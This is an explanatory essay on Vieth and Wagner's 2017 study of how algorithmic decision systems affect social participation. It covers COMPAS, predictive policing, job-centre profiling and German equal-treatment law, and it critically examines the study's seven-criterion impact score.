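# "Teilhabe, ausgerechnet": Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner's 2017 study of algorithms and participation in society

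## The study and its idea of participation

*Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* (2017), by Kilian Vieth and Ben Wagner, is a German working paper on how algorithms affect people's chances to take part in society. It looks at ten areas in which software helps to judge people, from job applications to car insurance. To help others decide which systems to examine first, it proposes a score for ranking them by how strongly they could affect those chances. Vieth and Wagner worked from existing research and did not run experiments or gather their own data. The title is a pun on *ausgerechnet*, which means both "calculated" and "of all things".

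The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in the German town of Gütersloh with close ties to the Bertelsmann media group, commissioned the paper and published it in June 2017 as the second in its series of discussion papers on the ethics of algorithms. Two of the foundation's staff, Ralph Müller-Eiselt and Konrad Lischka, wrote the preface. They ask readers to compare software that prices car insurance by monitoring how people drive with software that predicts for the police which streets burglars are likely to visit. Vieth and Wagner's score ranks the police software as the greater concern, although monitoring every driver may well feel more menacing. Müller-Eiselt and Lischka wanted a fixed set of questions that people can apply to every system, whatever their gut feeling.

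The Bertelsmann Stiftung released the text under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 3.0 DE), which lets anyone copy and alter it if they credit the source, mark their changes and share the result under the same terms. The preface invites readers to adapt the method, apply it to new cases and criticise it. In its announcement, the foundation called the tool a first attempt to make the debate about algorithms more objective. An English edition followed, Vieth and Wagner's *Calculated participation* (2017). Its imprint is also dated June 2017, but the foundation's catalogue gives 24 August as the publication date. A separate English summary has a similar title, *Calculating participation* (2017).

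In 2017 Vieth managed a project on European surveillance reform at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. Wagner seems to have changed jobs between the two editions. The German one lists him as a member of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a foreign-policy institute in Berlin, and the English one as an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Both had worked at the Centre for Internet and Human Rights, which Wagner founded, at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). Vieth, now Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, is Head of Policy at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decision systems. His profile there lists the public sector's use of algorithms among his main subjects. Wagner is University Professor of Human Rights and Technology at IT:U, the Interdisciplinary Transformation University Austria, according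 to his profile there. He has held that chair since 2025, according to the records of TU Delft, where he also directs a lab on AI, rights and justice. The two still write together, for instance in the *Introduction to the Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology* (2025), by Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues.

### What participation means here

German has two words for what English calls "participation". *Teilhabe* literally means having a part in something, while *Partizipation* usually means taking part, above all in decisions. Vieth and Wagner wrote about *Teilhabe*, so their subject is broader than the elections, petitions and public consultations that the English word can suggest.

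The study's idea of participation has two halves. The first is the equal inclusion of individuals and organisations in political decision-making and in the forming of political opinion that precedes it, which Vieth and Wagner equate with political equality. The second is the fair inclusion of everyone in social, cultural and economic development, meaning a share in what a society has achieved. Vieth and Wagner take their list of what that share contains from the advisory council to the German government's integration commissioner. The list includes good housing, health protection, education, access to the labour market, leisure and the freedom to shape one's own life.

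The definition calls for *equal* inclusion in politics but only *fair* inclusion in the rest of life, so people can have very different salaries and flats without breaching it. Vieth and Wagner don't say how large these differences may be, but they do set a minimum. Participation presupposes that everyone's material means lie above the minimum needed to take part in social life. They call this condition *Sockelgleichheit*, roughly "equality at the base", a term from Meyer (2016). They point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1966 United Nations covenant on economic, social and cultural rights for elements of that base. Above the minimum, they care more about chances than results. They ask for targeted investment in people's abilities, and they make the state and the community responsible for continually enabling each person to use the opportunities open to them. The English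 edition blurs this a little by translating *chancengerechte Teilhabe*, participation with fair chances, as "equal participation".

All of this goes well beyond a ban on discrimination. Discrimination means that one group fares worse than another. Suppose a welfare office installs software that wrongly stops the payments of one claimant in ten, spread evenly over men and women, young and old, natives and immigrants. A test for discrimination would show no problem, even though a tenth of the claimants may have dropped below the floor. Vieth and Wagner have similar worries about platform work, meaning jobs that people get through an app. Software that hands out and rates the work can weaken privacy and collective representation for every worker on the platform. Discrimination is therefore only one of the seven criteria in their score.

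*Teilhabe* is harder to distinguish from *Partizipation*, and the German text doesn't fully separate them, since the second half of the definition includes the phrase "faire Partizipation". This overlap is common. Altmeppen (2019), in *Teilhabe*, an entry in a series on the basic concepts of media ethics, observed that scholars often use *Partizipation* where they could say *Teilhabe*, and that some define one by the other. Altmeppen divides *Teilhabe* into economic, cultural, social and political dimensions, the same four that appear in Vieth and Wagner's definition.

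Altmeppen differs from Vieth and Wagner on who decides what *Teilhabe* means. He sees it as a norm that a society negotiates in public and never finishes negotiating. He adds that the big social media platforms often offer only the appearance of *Teilhabe*, since the companies write and control the rules. Vieth and Wagner need a definition stable enough to score software against. But they concede that the choice and weighting of their criteria depend on how one defines participation, and that anyone who wants to set a threshold on the score should first make their own definition explicit.

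### Algorithms, models and decisions

Vieth and Wagner define an algorithm as a precisely specified sequence of steps that turns an input into a desired output. One way to sort a list of numbers, for example, is to compare each neighbouring pair, swap them if they are in the wrong order, and go through the list again until no pair needs swapping. A baking recipe has the same form, except that a computer needs an exact weight instead of a pinch of salt. The definition does not require a computer, so a clerk working through a script also carries out an algorithm. Bureaucracies have long run on such scripts, but Vieth and Wagner leave them aside to focus on cases that raise new questions.

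When people argue in public about "algorithms", they usually mean the role of technology in society rather than sorting procedures. Vieth and Wagner therefore study algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the entire process from collecting and analysing data to interpreting the results and reaching a decision or recommendation. The algorithm may help a person decide or may decide alone, and in practice the two are often hard to tell apart. A recruiter who receives applications already sorted by software still makes the formal decision. Citing research on probation by Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull (2009), Vieth and Wagner think the recruiter is rather unlikely to overturn the sorting. Because ADM includes more than the software, this deference falls within the study's scope.

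In the simplest systems a programmer writes the rules, but a learning algorithm derives them from examples. It first processes cases that people have labelled, such as pictures marked as showing a face or not, and extracts features that go with a face, such as edges and shading. It then applies the resulting rules to new pictures. The patterns are usually correlations, and Vieth and Wagner warn against taking them for causes. Their example is the American retailer Target, which found that it could identify pregnant women with some accuracy from the unusual combination of products they buy. They also note that forecasts based on such patterns hold for groups but cannot be precise about individuals, which is a problem if the purpose is to judge individuals.

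Their most useful definition is that of a *model*, the simplified picture of reality that an algorithm processes in place of reality itself. They explain it with a route planner. "Show me how to get from A to B" is an incomplete instruction, because it can mean the shortest route in kilometres, the fastest in minutes or the cheapest, for example one without toll roads. Suppose a country road runs 45 kilometres and takes 55 minutes, while a motorway runs 60 kilometres, takes 40 minutes and costs 8 euros in tolls. The algorithm can use the same mathematics in all three cases, giving every stretch of road a number, adding up the numbers along each route and choosing the route with the lowest total. It chooses the country road if the numbers are kilometres or tolls, and the motorway if they are minutes. Somebody has also decided beforehand to assume that the traveller has a car.

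Vieth and Wagner conclude from this example that participation usually depends less on an algorithm's mathematical construction than on how people turn concepts into measurements, what questions they want answered, whether they pick a suitable algorithm and what data they collect. Friendship, the relevance of a news item and the suitability of a job applicant have no unit of measurement, so someone has to choose a stand-in for each. If the stand-in for suitability is an unbroken employment record, people who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness will rank lower, and no refinement of the calculation will correct that.

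This seems right, but "usually" is Vieth and Wagner's judgement. They support it with the route planner example and a reference to the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, without counting the cases in which measurement rather than mathematics did the damage. The two are also hard to separate in learning algorithms. How heavily the training penalises one kind of error against another looks like a technical setting, but it helps decide who bears the mistakes, so it could belong to either category. The classification matters little in practice, because an auditor who checks only that the code computes correctly will miss much of what affects people.

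### People around the machine

Choices like these are one part of what Vieth and Wagner call social embeddedness. People set a system's goals, design and install it, interpret its results and determine the consequences, or at least their possible range. People also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Vieth and Wagner call algorithms social constructs and cite the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that the design of technical things can settle political questions. They conclude that researchers should never examine an algorithm in isolation. They also see a loss when software replaces officials, who can make exceptions for unusual cases. Following Spiekermann (2015), they hold that nobody can automate this discretion, which is a safer claim about the systems of 2017 than about today's language models.

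Vieth and Wagner argue throughout against technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society has to adjust, which they consider widespread. They argue that because technology is malleable, people should first debate which goals a system is to serve and then derive the conditions for its use from that debate, instead of deferring to supposed technical constraints. Those who skip this step still build goals into the system as unspoken assumptions, and they risk restricting other people's participation. This makes the design of technology a question of power, and Vieth and Wagner call algorithms today's instruments of power.

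The Bertelsmann Stiftung, which funded the study, held much the same outlook. Its Ethics of Algorithms project, which ran from 2017 to 2022, was based on the belief that the good of society should take precedence over technical feasibility. The foundation's *Position Paper* (2017), published that July, criticised the debate on digitalisation for focusing too often on dangers and technology, and called for more attention to the opportunities for shaping both the process and its effects. Vieth and Wagner share this optimism. They write that without algorithms, society could neither solve its pressing problems nor make fair participation possible. This is hard to dispute for digital society as a whole, but much less obvious for a single system that a society can decline to use, such as software that helps decide who gets parole. Vieth and Wagner ask how much influence by algorithms is acceptable,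 but do not discuss when algorithms should have no influence at all.

Vieth and Wagner conclude that algorithms as decision aids are neither good nor bad in themselves. This conclusion about algorithms in general is compatible with their insistence that technology is never neutral, since any particular system carries the values of the people who made it. Those values, together with how people use the system, can widen or narrow participation.

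Vieth and Wagner add that an algorithm can in many contexts be superior to inconsistent and biased human decisions. They cite the psychologists Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' forecasts with statistical ones in 1954, and Daniel Kahneman. The English edition goes further, stating that ADM systems make it possible to avoid such inconsistencies and biases. This is plausible for inconsistency, since a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same case every time. But a prejudiced rule also applies its prejudice every time, and Vieth and Wagner themselves warn that using an ADM system does not make the overall process any less prone to bias. They also note that automation replaces many scattered decision-makers with one central system. Applicants turned away by a prejudiced personnel officer at one firm may still find a fairer one elsewhere, but if all the firms in a region buy the same software,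 they may have no fairer firm to apply to.

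## What the cases show about discrimination and opacity

Vieth and Wagner look at ten uses of software, two in each of five fields: employment, public safety, public opinion, public services and marketing. They relied heavily on Lischka and Klingel's *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* (2017), the first paper in the same Bertelsmann series, for hiring, policing, the courts and lead poisoning. They chose cases to show how varied the effects on participation can be, so the ten can't be used to estimate how common discrimination by software is.

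### Hiring, burglary forecasts, job centres and lead paint

Surveys suggest that 60 to 70 percent of job applicants in Britain and the United States go through automated tests and selection procedures. The software often rejects people after an online test, before anyone has read their application. The employer sets the share rejected, which one test provider put at around 30 percent. Researchers dispute whether the personality tests predict how well people work, and there is evidence that some procedures disadvantage people from poor neighbourhoods or with medical conditions. Employers use these procedures mainly for low-paid jobs, where there are many applicants and wrongly rejecting one costs the firm little. Vieth and Wagner therefore expect firms to spend little on checking them. Computerised selection was much less common in Germany, where only 60 of the 1,000 largest companies used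 it in 2016, according to Lischka and Klingel.

In the United States, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, has since sued the software company Workday after employers that used its products had rejected him more than a hundred times. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join.

Precobs, a German program for forecasting burglaries, relies on the "near repeat" theory that one break-in raises the risk of others nearby. It searches a few details of each burglary, such as the time, type of building, loot and method of entry, for the pattern of a serial offender. The police then send patrols to the surrounding area. Vieth and Wagner count 14 German trials and pilot projects in predictive policing, but cite no finding that Precobs discriminated. Forecasting burglary carries a fairly low risk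 of discrimination, because victims report break-ins regardless of where the police patrol. But police mostly find drug offences by looking for them, so a forecast that sends officers to one district can lead them to record more offences there, which then seem to confirm the forecast.

The doubts about Precobs turned out to be about whether it was useful. Dominik Gerstner of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated the trial in Baden-Württemberg and judged that any effect on burglaries was probably moderate and hard to establish. Burglaries were falling across Germany at the time. The state stopped using the program in 2019.

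Chicago's police went further and scored individuals. They put about 1,400 people with criminal records on a list and gave each a score from 1 to 500 for their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that only three of the 405 people murdered in the first year had been on the list. It also found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to look for suspects. The police dropped the list in 2019.

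In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, which determined the training or other help they could get. Software calculated a score from a questionnaire and from data that included age, gender, disability and family status. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights organisation, investigated the system and criticised its lack of transparency and accountability. In June 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have laid down the rules on the data in a statute instead of a ministerial regulation, and in 2019 Poland abolished the profiling. The ruling concerned the system's legal basis and did not settle whether the scoring was discriminatory.

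The clearest beneficial case is Chicago's attempt to prevent lead poisoning. Almost 90 percent of the city's homes date from before 1978, when the United States banned lead paint, and in 2013 a tenth of Chicago's children under six had more lead in their blood than the official limit. The city usually acted only after a doctor had found lead in a child's blood. With the University of Chicago, it developed software that ranks buildings and children by risk, using 2.5 million blood tests and 120,000 building inspections from two decades. Inspectors could then visit the most dangerous homes first. In a validation the researchers published in 2020, their model identified children at risk better than a simpler statistical method did.

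Vieth and Wagner admit that renovating every home would work better, but call the ranking a major improvement while money is short. Lischka and Klingel are more sceptical about the shortage itself. In 2015 the city had eleven inspectors and three nurses for this work, less than a quarter of the 2010 staff. A better list may only make up for some of those cuts, and it can distract from whether the city should spend more. The risk of discrimination also differs from the other cases, because here a high score brings a family help and the model harms the people it overlooks.

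Vieth and Wagner's other five cases concern platform work, online content and marketing:

- On work platforms, ratings sometimes take the place of a manager's instructions and help decide who gets the next job.
- Facebook showed some users in 2010 which of their friends had voted, and raised turnout among them by about 0.4 percent, which could in theory decide a close election.
- Online services also filter and remove posts automatically, often under their own terms of business rather than the law.
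- In online advertising, researchers found that Google showed fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs to profiles marked as female than to those marked as male, but could not find out why.
- The British car insurer Admiral planned to set prices for new drivers by analysing their Facebook profiles, until Facebook refused.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a program by the American company Northpointe, estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. It turns the answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 to 10. Some answers come from police files and others from the offenders themselves, who have to say, for example, whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Northpointe has not disclosed how much each answer counts. The score ranks the person against a comparison group of 7,381 offenders, so a 10 means the riskiest tenth of that group, not a specific probability of reoffending.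 American courts use such scores in decisions on bail and early release, and sometimes in sentencing. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis received eight and a half years in prison after fleeing from the police in a car used in a shooting. The judge said that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community.

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, about 45 percent of Black defendants had received a higher-risk rating, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied that this reflected a real difference in reoffending rates, not bias in the test. They held that a score should mean the same risk whoever receives it, a standard COMPAS came close to meeting. Among those with a higher-risk rating,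 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct, and a simple example shows how that is possible. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, a test catches 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
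| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if two groups reoffend at different rates and the forecast is imperfect, no test can have the same reliability, rate of false alarms and rate of missed reoffenders in both groups.

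The two percentages are easy to mix up. In *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, a background paper from the German parliament's technology assessment office, Kolleck and Orwat (2020) state that 45 percent of Black people in the high-risk group stayed law-abiding. But ProPublica had calculated the share of law-abiding people who got a higher-risk rating.

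Lischka and Klingel argue that a society should debate which standard it wants before its courts use the software. This seems right. In the United States, the debate began only after courts had used such tools for years. But a debate about standards would not remove any bias in the records of arrests or charges that both standards rely on. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the records will overstate how often Black people reoffend. Prison also hides some errors. If the test wrongly rates someone as dangerous and a judge therefore locks them up, they have no chance to show that the forecast was wrong.

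COMPAS also has a more basic weakness. Its makers put its quality at 70 percent, a figure that Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, reproduced from ProPublica's data. It means that when one person who reoffended is compared with one who did not, the reoffender has the higher score in 70 percent of such pairs. But a judge, who is not choosing between two defendants, needs to know how many people in the high-risk class go on to reoffend. Krafft and Zweig found that about half did, and only 20 percent for serious offences such as robbery and assault.

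Courts kept using COMPAS despite this. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal and let judges continue to use the scores if they receive a written warning about their limitations and do not let the score determine the sentence. Northpointe renamed itself Equivant in 2017 and kept selling the program.

### Four kinds of opacity

The study describes four obstacles to seeing what a system does, and each needs a different remedy, although people often call all such systems "black boxes".

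Trade secrecy is one reason for the opacity. Northpointe does not disclose its weights, and the German insurer Allianz did not disclose how its app for young drivers calculates a discount from braking and speeding. A legislature could simply require publication, but that can make manipulation easier. Krafft and Zweig recall that website owners began to manipulate their rankings soon after Google published its PageRank method in 1998.

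Complexity is harder to remedy. Vieth and Wagner note that many calculations, especially those of learning algorithms, have become too complicated for people to retrace. In such cases, publishing the code would help very little. But complexity did not make the Polish system or COMPAS controversial, since both work from questionnaires and the public could have learned a good deal from a short list of weights.

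Users may also lack the time, information or expertise to check a case. The Polish clerks could overrule the software but almost never did. Better documentation would not have helped a clerk with a queue of people waiting. Checking cases takes more staff and more time per case, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

Finally, a pattern may be visible only across many decisions. Even if an employer tells a rejected applicant the test, the weights, her score and the threshold, she can't tell whether the test rejects women more often than equally good men. Vieth and Wagner's case for scrutiny depends most on this kind of opacity.

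### Why individual complaints may not be enough

Vieth and Wagner do not set out a formal argument for outside scrutiny, but one can reconstruct it from their remarks on newsfeeds and job applications:

1. A single personalised decision does not reveal discrimination.
2. Disadvantage to a group shows only when someone compares many decisions.
3. The people affected see only their own case.
4. Individual complaints therefore cannot suffice, and someone outside has to examine the system.

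The claim about single decisions holds for a COMPAS score or a failed personality test, and even where a person has good reason to be suspicious. A delivery service locked a Black driver out of his work account because its facial recognition did not recognise him. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, Lorch and Streitbörger (2026) attribute this to the under-representation of marginalised groups in the data. But a bad camera can lock out any driver, so distinguishing between the two explanations requires error rates for many drivers.

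Discrimination can be seen without statistics when the rule itself mentions a protected characteristic. Austria's employment service published the formula it used to sort job-seekers. Kolleck and Orwat report that the formula deducted points for being a woman, and deducted more if a woman, but not a man, had caring duties. It is less obvious whether this harmed women, because the service gave the most support to the middle group, and a deduction could move a woman into that group.

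This also weakens the second premise, in which the word "only" is too strong. In most of the cases, though, comparison was necessary. ProPublica needed thousands of records, and the researchers who studied Google's advertisements had to create artificial users. But comparison has limits. The advertising study found a pattern but not its cause, and people with different ideas of fairness drew opposite conclusions from the COMPAS data. An auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and German companies seldom record their applicants' ethnic background.

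Defendants and job applicants usually see only their own case. This is less true of platform workers, who can compare experiences online, or of someone like Mobley, who encountered the same company's software repeatedly.

The conclusion also requires the premise that operators won't find and correct the problem themselves. Vieth and Wagner give some support for this when they point out that employers have little reason to test their software for low-paid jobs. With that premise, the argument is convincing if it means that complaints need to be combined with outside scrutiny, not that complaints are useless. The scrutiny need not involve the code. Krafft and Zweig tested COMPAS using only published inputs, scores and outcomes. They had this data because ProPublica could obtain public records in Florida, but a private employer has no comparable duty to release its files. For systems that the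 state uses, Krafft and Zweig do not think such tests are enough and also call for quality control during development.

Software is also easier to test for discrimination than people are. Some German employers reject applicants with foreign-sounding names, but it is hard to prove that a particular personnel officer did so. An auditor with access to selection software can submit the same application a thousand times under different names and compare the results. Vieth and Wagner write that such systems could reduce discrimination if someone discloses and reviews the assumptions behind them. Northpointe did not meet this demanding condition.

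### What German anti-discrimination law covers

Vieth and Wagner's legal starting point is the General Equal Treatment Act (AGG), which came into force in August 2006 and prohibits discrimination on grounds of race or ethnic origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual identity. The Act applies mainly to employment and to private contracts such as those for housing and insurance. It largely does not cover police forces that forecast burglaries or job centres that sort the unemployed, although the constitution's guarantee of equality binds them. In the parliamentary lobby register entry *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes (AGG)* (2026), BAG KJS, a Catholic association for youth social work, calls for express protection against discrimination by the state.

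The AGG does not list income or neighbourhood as protected grounds, but it can cover them indirectly because it also forbids apparently neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criteria serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Vieth and Wagner imagine software that rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods, which might have many immigrants or many people on low incomes. A rejected applicant may have a claim if the neighbourhood is a proxy for ethnic origin, but probably not if it is a proxy only for poverty. Under their idea of participation, which includes a material minimum for everyone, the rejection would be a loss of participation in either case.

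Claimants also have to find evidence, but they need only prove facts that suggest discrimination. The other side must then prove that there was none. This can work well when a person made the decision. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *20 Jahre Gleichbehandlungsgesetz* (2026) reports that a woman won damages under the AGG after her Pakistani name had kept her from getting a flat viewing. In such cases a flat-hunter can get evidence by applying again under a German name and comparing the replies, whereas an applicant who has failed an online test can rarely retake it under another identity.

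The government is now trying to reform the Act. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026), people would have four months instead of two to assert a claim. They could also take it to a free arbitration office at the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, whose arbitrators could ask the other side for information and documents. That might help with trade secrecy in individual cases. But the bill doesn't change the protected grounds, apart from a new word for "age", so poverty and address would still not be among them.

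Parliament first debated the bill in June 2026. Its legal affairs committee heard experts on 5 October, and they disagreed about the bill, according to the Bundestag's *Expertenstreit um die Novelle zum Antidiskriminierungsgesetz* (2026). Von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, judged that the draft only partly achieves its own aims. Saskia Esken, who is responsible for the bill in the Social Democrats' (SPD) parliamentary group, said that Germany would still need a substantial reform afterwards. In November Lorch and Streitbörger criticised the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination altogether. The draft also gives associations no right to sue on behalf of a whole group. Kolleck and Orwat had discussed this option in 2020, and it would best fit harm that is visible only across many cases.

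## How the study scores a system's potential impact

To score a system by Vieth and Wagner's method, a rater answers two yes-or-no questions and then gives up to two points for each of seven criteria. The result is the system's potential impact on participation (PIP), on a scale from 0 to 14:

PIP = VA1 × VA2 × (A1 + A2 + SE1 + SE2 + C1 + C2 + C3)

VA1 and VA2 are the pre-selection (*Vorauswahl*) filters. VA1 is 1 if a computer runs the algorithm and 0 if people apply it by hand. VA2 is 1 if the system evaluates people, or characteristics and products that clearly belong to them, and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the seven criteria is multiplied by both filters, so the score equals that sum if both are 1 and is zero if either is 0.

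| Criterion | What the rater asks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Competition | How powerful is the operator, and does it have real competitors? | 1 for weak competition, 2 for a monopoly or oligopoly |
| A2 Dependency | Can people replace the system or do without it? | 1 if it creates dependency, 2 if switching costs too much |
| SE1 Self-determination | Can the user still change the outcome? | 1 or 2 if human influence is largely a formality |
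| SE2 Adaptation | Do people defer to the system or adjust to it? | 1 if it has social authority, 2 if users change their behaviour a lot |
| C1 Reach | How many people does it affect? | 1 or 2, rising with the number |
| C2 System change | Does it change the principles of its surroundings, such as solidarity? | 1 or 2 |
| C3 Discrimination | Does it put people or groups at a structural disadvantage, or could it? | 1 or 2 |

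The letters stand for actors, social embeddedness and consequences. None of the criteria concerns the technology itself. Raters may give half points, and they give 0 if a criterion doesn't apply or they can't assess it quickly.

Some criteria are broader than they sound. Visa software counts as a monopoly even if a private company supplies it, because travellers cannot avoid the state's power over visas. Vieth and Wagner illustrate system change with public health insurance. If an algorithm began to set part of each person's contribution by individual factors instead of ability to pay, it would weaken the solidarity that the insurance is based on.

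The score ranks systems for closer study, so a system with 11 points should come before one with 3. A high score means that the operator should meet higher standards. It doesn't count against the system itself, since a system with a large potential impact may also do a lot of good. Vieth and Wagner imagine a check of two or three pages, similar to one from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, and say it can't replace a thorough evaluation.

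### The four published examples

Vieth and Wagner scored four systems themselves.

| | Spell checking | Predictive policing | Platform work | Telematics car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA1 Digital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VA2 Evaluates people | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 Competition | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 Dependency | – | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SE1 Self-determination | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| SE2 Adaptation | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
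| C1 Reach | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 System change | – | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C3 Discrimination | – | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **PIP** | **0** | **10.5** | **7.5** | **2.5** |

Spell checking is digital, but in Vieth and Wagner's view it does not evaluate people, so VA2 is 0 and the rater can stop there. The 0 is not obvious, because VA2 also covers people's products, such as social media posts, and a letter is a product of its writer. The score makes sense as long as the program only marks words for the writer to correct. If an employer used the same program to reject every application with more than three mistakes, VA2 would have to be 1. Raters therefore need to score a particular use of a program.

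Predictive policing gets 2 for competition because the police have a monopoly on the use of force, and 2 for dependency because everybody depends on public safety. Officers seem to keep at least some of their own judgement (0.5), and people are likely to treat the forecasts as authoritative (1). Only a few cities were running pilot projects, so the reach is moderate (1). The software could change the structure of police work (2) and has a high potential to reduce or worsen discrimination (2).

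The 2 for dependency is doubtful. People depend on the police, but not necessarily on the software, and the police in Baden-Württemberg kept working after the state dropped its forecasting program. A rater who scored only the software might give 0, for a total of 8.5. Vieth and Wagner could reply that they study the whole decision process, which includes the police. That is consistent with their definitions, but it means almost any police software gets four points before the rater has looked at what it does.

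Platform work gets 0 for competition, because many platforms compete. Workers can still become dependent on one platform if they can't take their ratings and work history elsewhere (1). The software limits their freedom (1.5), and Vieth and Wagner expect them to adapt to it considerably (2). Reach across all industries also gets 0, because it was too hard to assess quickly. Platforms could weaken employee representation (2), and there were first signs of discrimination (1). In the German text these signs concern customers, but the English edition leaves that word out, so its readers will probably think of the workers. The total is near the middle of the scale, and Vieth and Wagner recommend a closer study of each industry.

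Telematics insurance, in which an app monitors how people drive, scores 0 for competition and 0.5 for dependency, since drivers may be unable to take their digital record to another insurer. Customers seem to keep their autonomy (0), although they may drive more carefully (1). The insurance was voluntary and only for novice drivers, so it scores 0 for reach. Insurers could use the data after an accident, which might change how insurance works (0.5). The focus on novices might discriminate by age (0.5). Vieth and Wagner think a closer study could reasonably leave this system out.

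These examples also leave it unclear whose self-determination counts. Vieth and Wagner considered the officers in the policing example, the workers in the platform example and the customers in the insurance example. Residents of a street that the police patrol more heavily have no influence on the forecast. If the rater counted them instead of the officers, predictive policing would score 2 on this criterion and 12 in total.

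### Does a system that rates places evaluate people?

A mistake about one criterion changes the score by at most two points, but a mistake about a filter can change it by fourteen. Vieth and Wagner write, without explaining why, that predictive policing evaluates human characteristics, but burglary forecasts like those of Precobs rate areas. AlgorithmWatch's *Atlas der Automatisierung* (2019), a survey of automated decisions in Germany, notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply when such decisions concern areas instead of individual citizens. Whole neighbourhoods could still acquire a reputation as crime hotspots.

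Chicago's lead-paint software passes the filter because it ranks children as well as buildings. If the city ranked addresses only by the age and condition of the house, the score would drop to zero, even though inspectors might visit nearly the same families in nearly the same order.

The village of Wanzer, near the former border between East and West Germany, is a harder case. After Germany introduced a motorway toll for lorries, navigation devices began sending drivers through the village on the country road. This saved the drivers a few euros without much delay, but it exposed residents to noise and exhaust fumes on weekdays. AlgorithmWatch opened the atlas with this example to show that automated decisions can affect people who have no influence over them. Vieth and Wagner's definition of participation includes good living and housing conditions, and they use route planning to explain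 how much depends on the choice of a model. Yet a route planner scores 0 because it evaluates roads.

If a street counts as a characteristic of the people who live there, both the burglary forecast and the route planner pass the filter. Otherwise both fail, and the highest of the four published scores falls from 10.5 to 0. The best solution is probably to say that a burglary forecast predicts what people will do in a place, while a route planner predicts how long a journey takes. The policing example would then pass, but a ranking of old houses would not, and Wanzer would still score zero.

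Vieth and Wagner admit that the Volkswagen emissions scandal could be relevant to participation in particular cases, and exclude it only to keep the field manageable. AlgorithmWatch includes it because the fumes harm people's health, especially among children and older people.

The filter also excludes some systems that could score highly on the sum alone. A few manufacturers dominate the market for lifts, and a wheelchair user on the tenth floor depends completely on the lift. Without the filter, lift software could get 2 for competition and 2 for dependency, and rank above telematics insurance. A better filter might select systems whose output changes how people are treated compared with one another. It would include Wanzer and the ranking of houses but still exclude most lifts.

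### What the sum can hide

A hypothetical landlord with a few flats uses software that rejects everyone with a Turkish name. Other landlords compete with him, applicants don't depend on him, he can overrule the program, nobody adapts to it, it reaches few people and it doesn't change the housing market. The software scores 2 for discrimination and 0 on every other criterion. Its total of 2 is below the 2.5 for telematics insurance, where the concern about discrimination was slight.

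Vieth and Wagner have a partial answer, since one small landlord has little influence on participation in society as a whole and they say users can easily adjust the method. A user who cares most about equal treatment could count discrimination twice. A simpler change would be to examine any system that scores 2 on at least one criterion, whatever its total. That rule would select predictive policing, platform work and the landlord's software, but not telematics insurance.

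Adding the scores also means counting reach as just one more item on the list. In the sum, the difference between a hundred victims and ten million is at most two points. If a system disadvantages people, the harm grows with their number, so multiplying severity by reach would be more natural. But a zero for reach would then make the whole score zero, whatever the other ratings. Addition is defensible for a quick check, but small differences between totals mean very little.

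The scoring counts some facts twice. In the German preface, Müller-Eiselt and Lischka call the seven criteria independent of one another, a claim that the English edition leaves out. But a monopoly usually leaves people without an alternative, which is most of what dependency means, so a monopolist will often get four points for one fact. It still makes sense to ask about both monopoly and dependency, because they sometimes differ. In platform work, for example, workers can depend on one platform although many compete. However, the two scores tend to rise together, which moves the systems of states and very large companies up the ranking without anyone having decided that it should.

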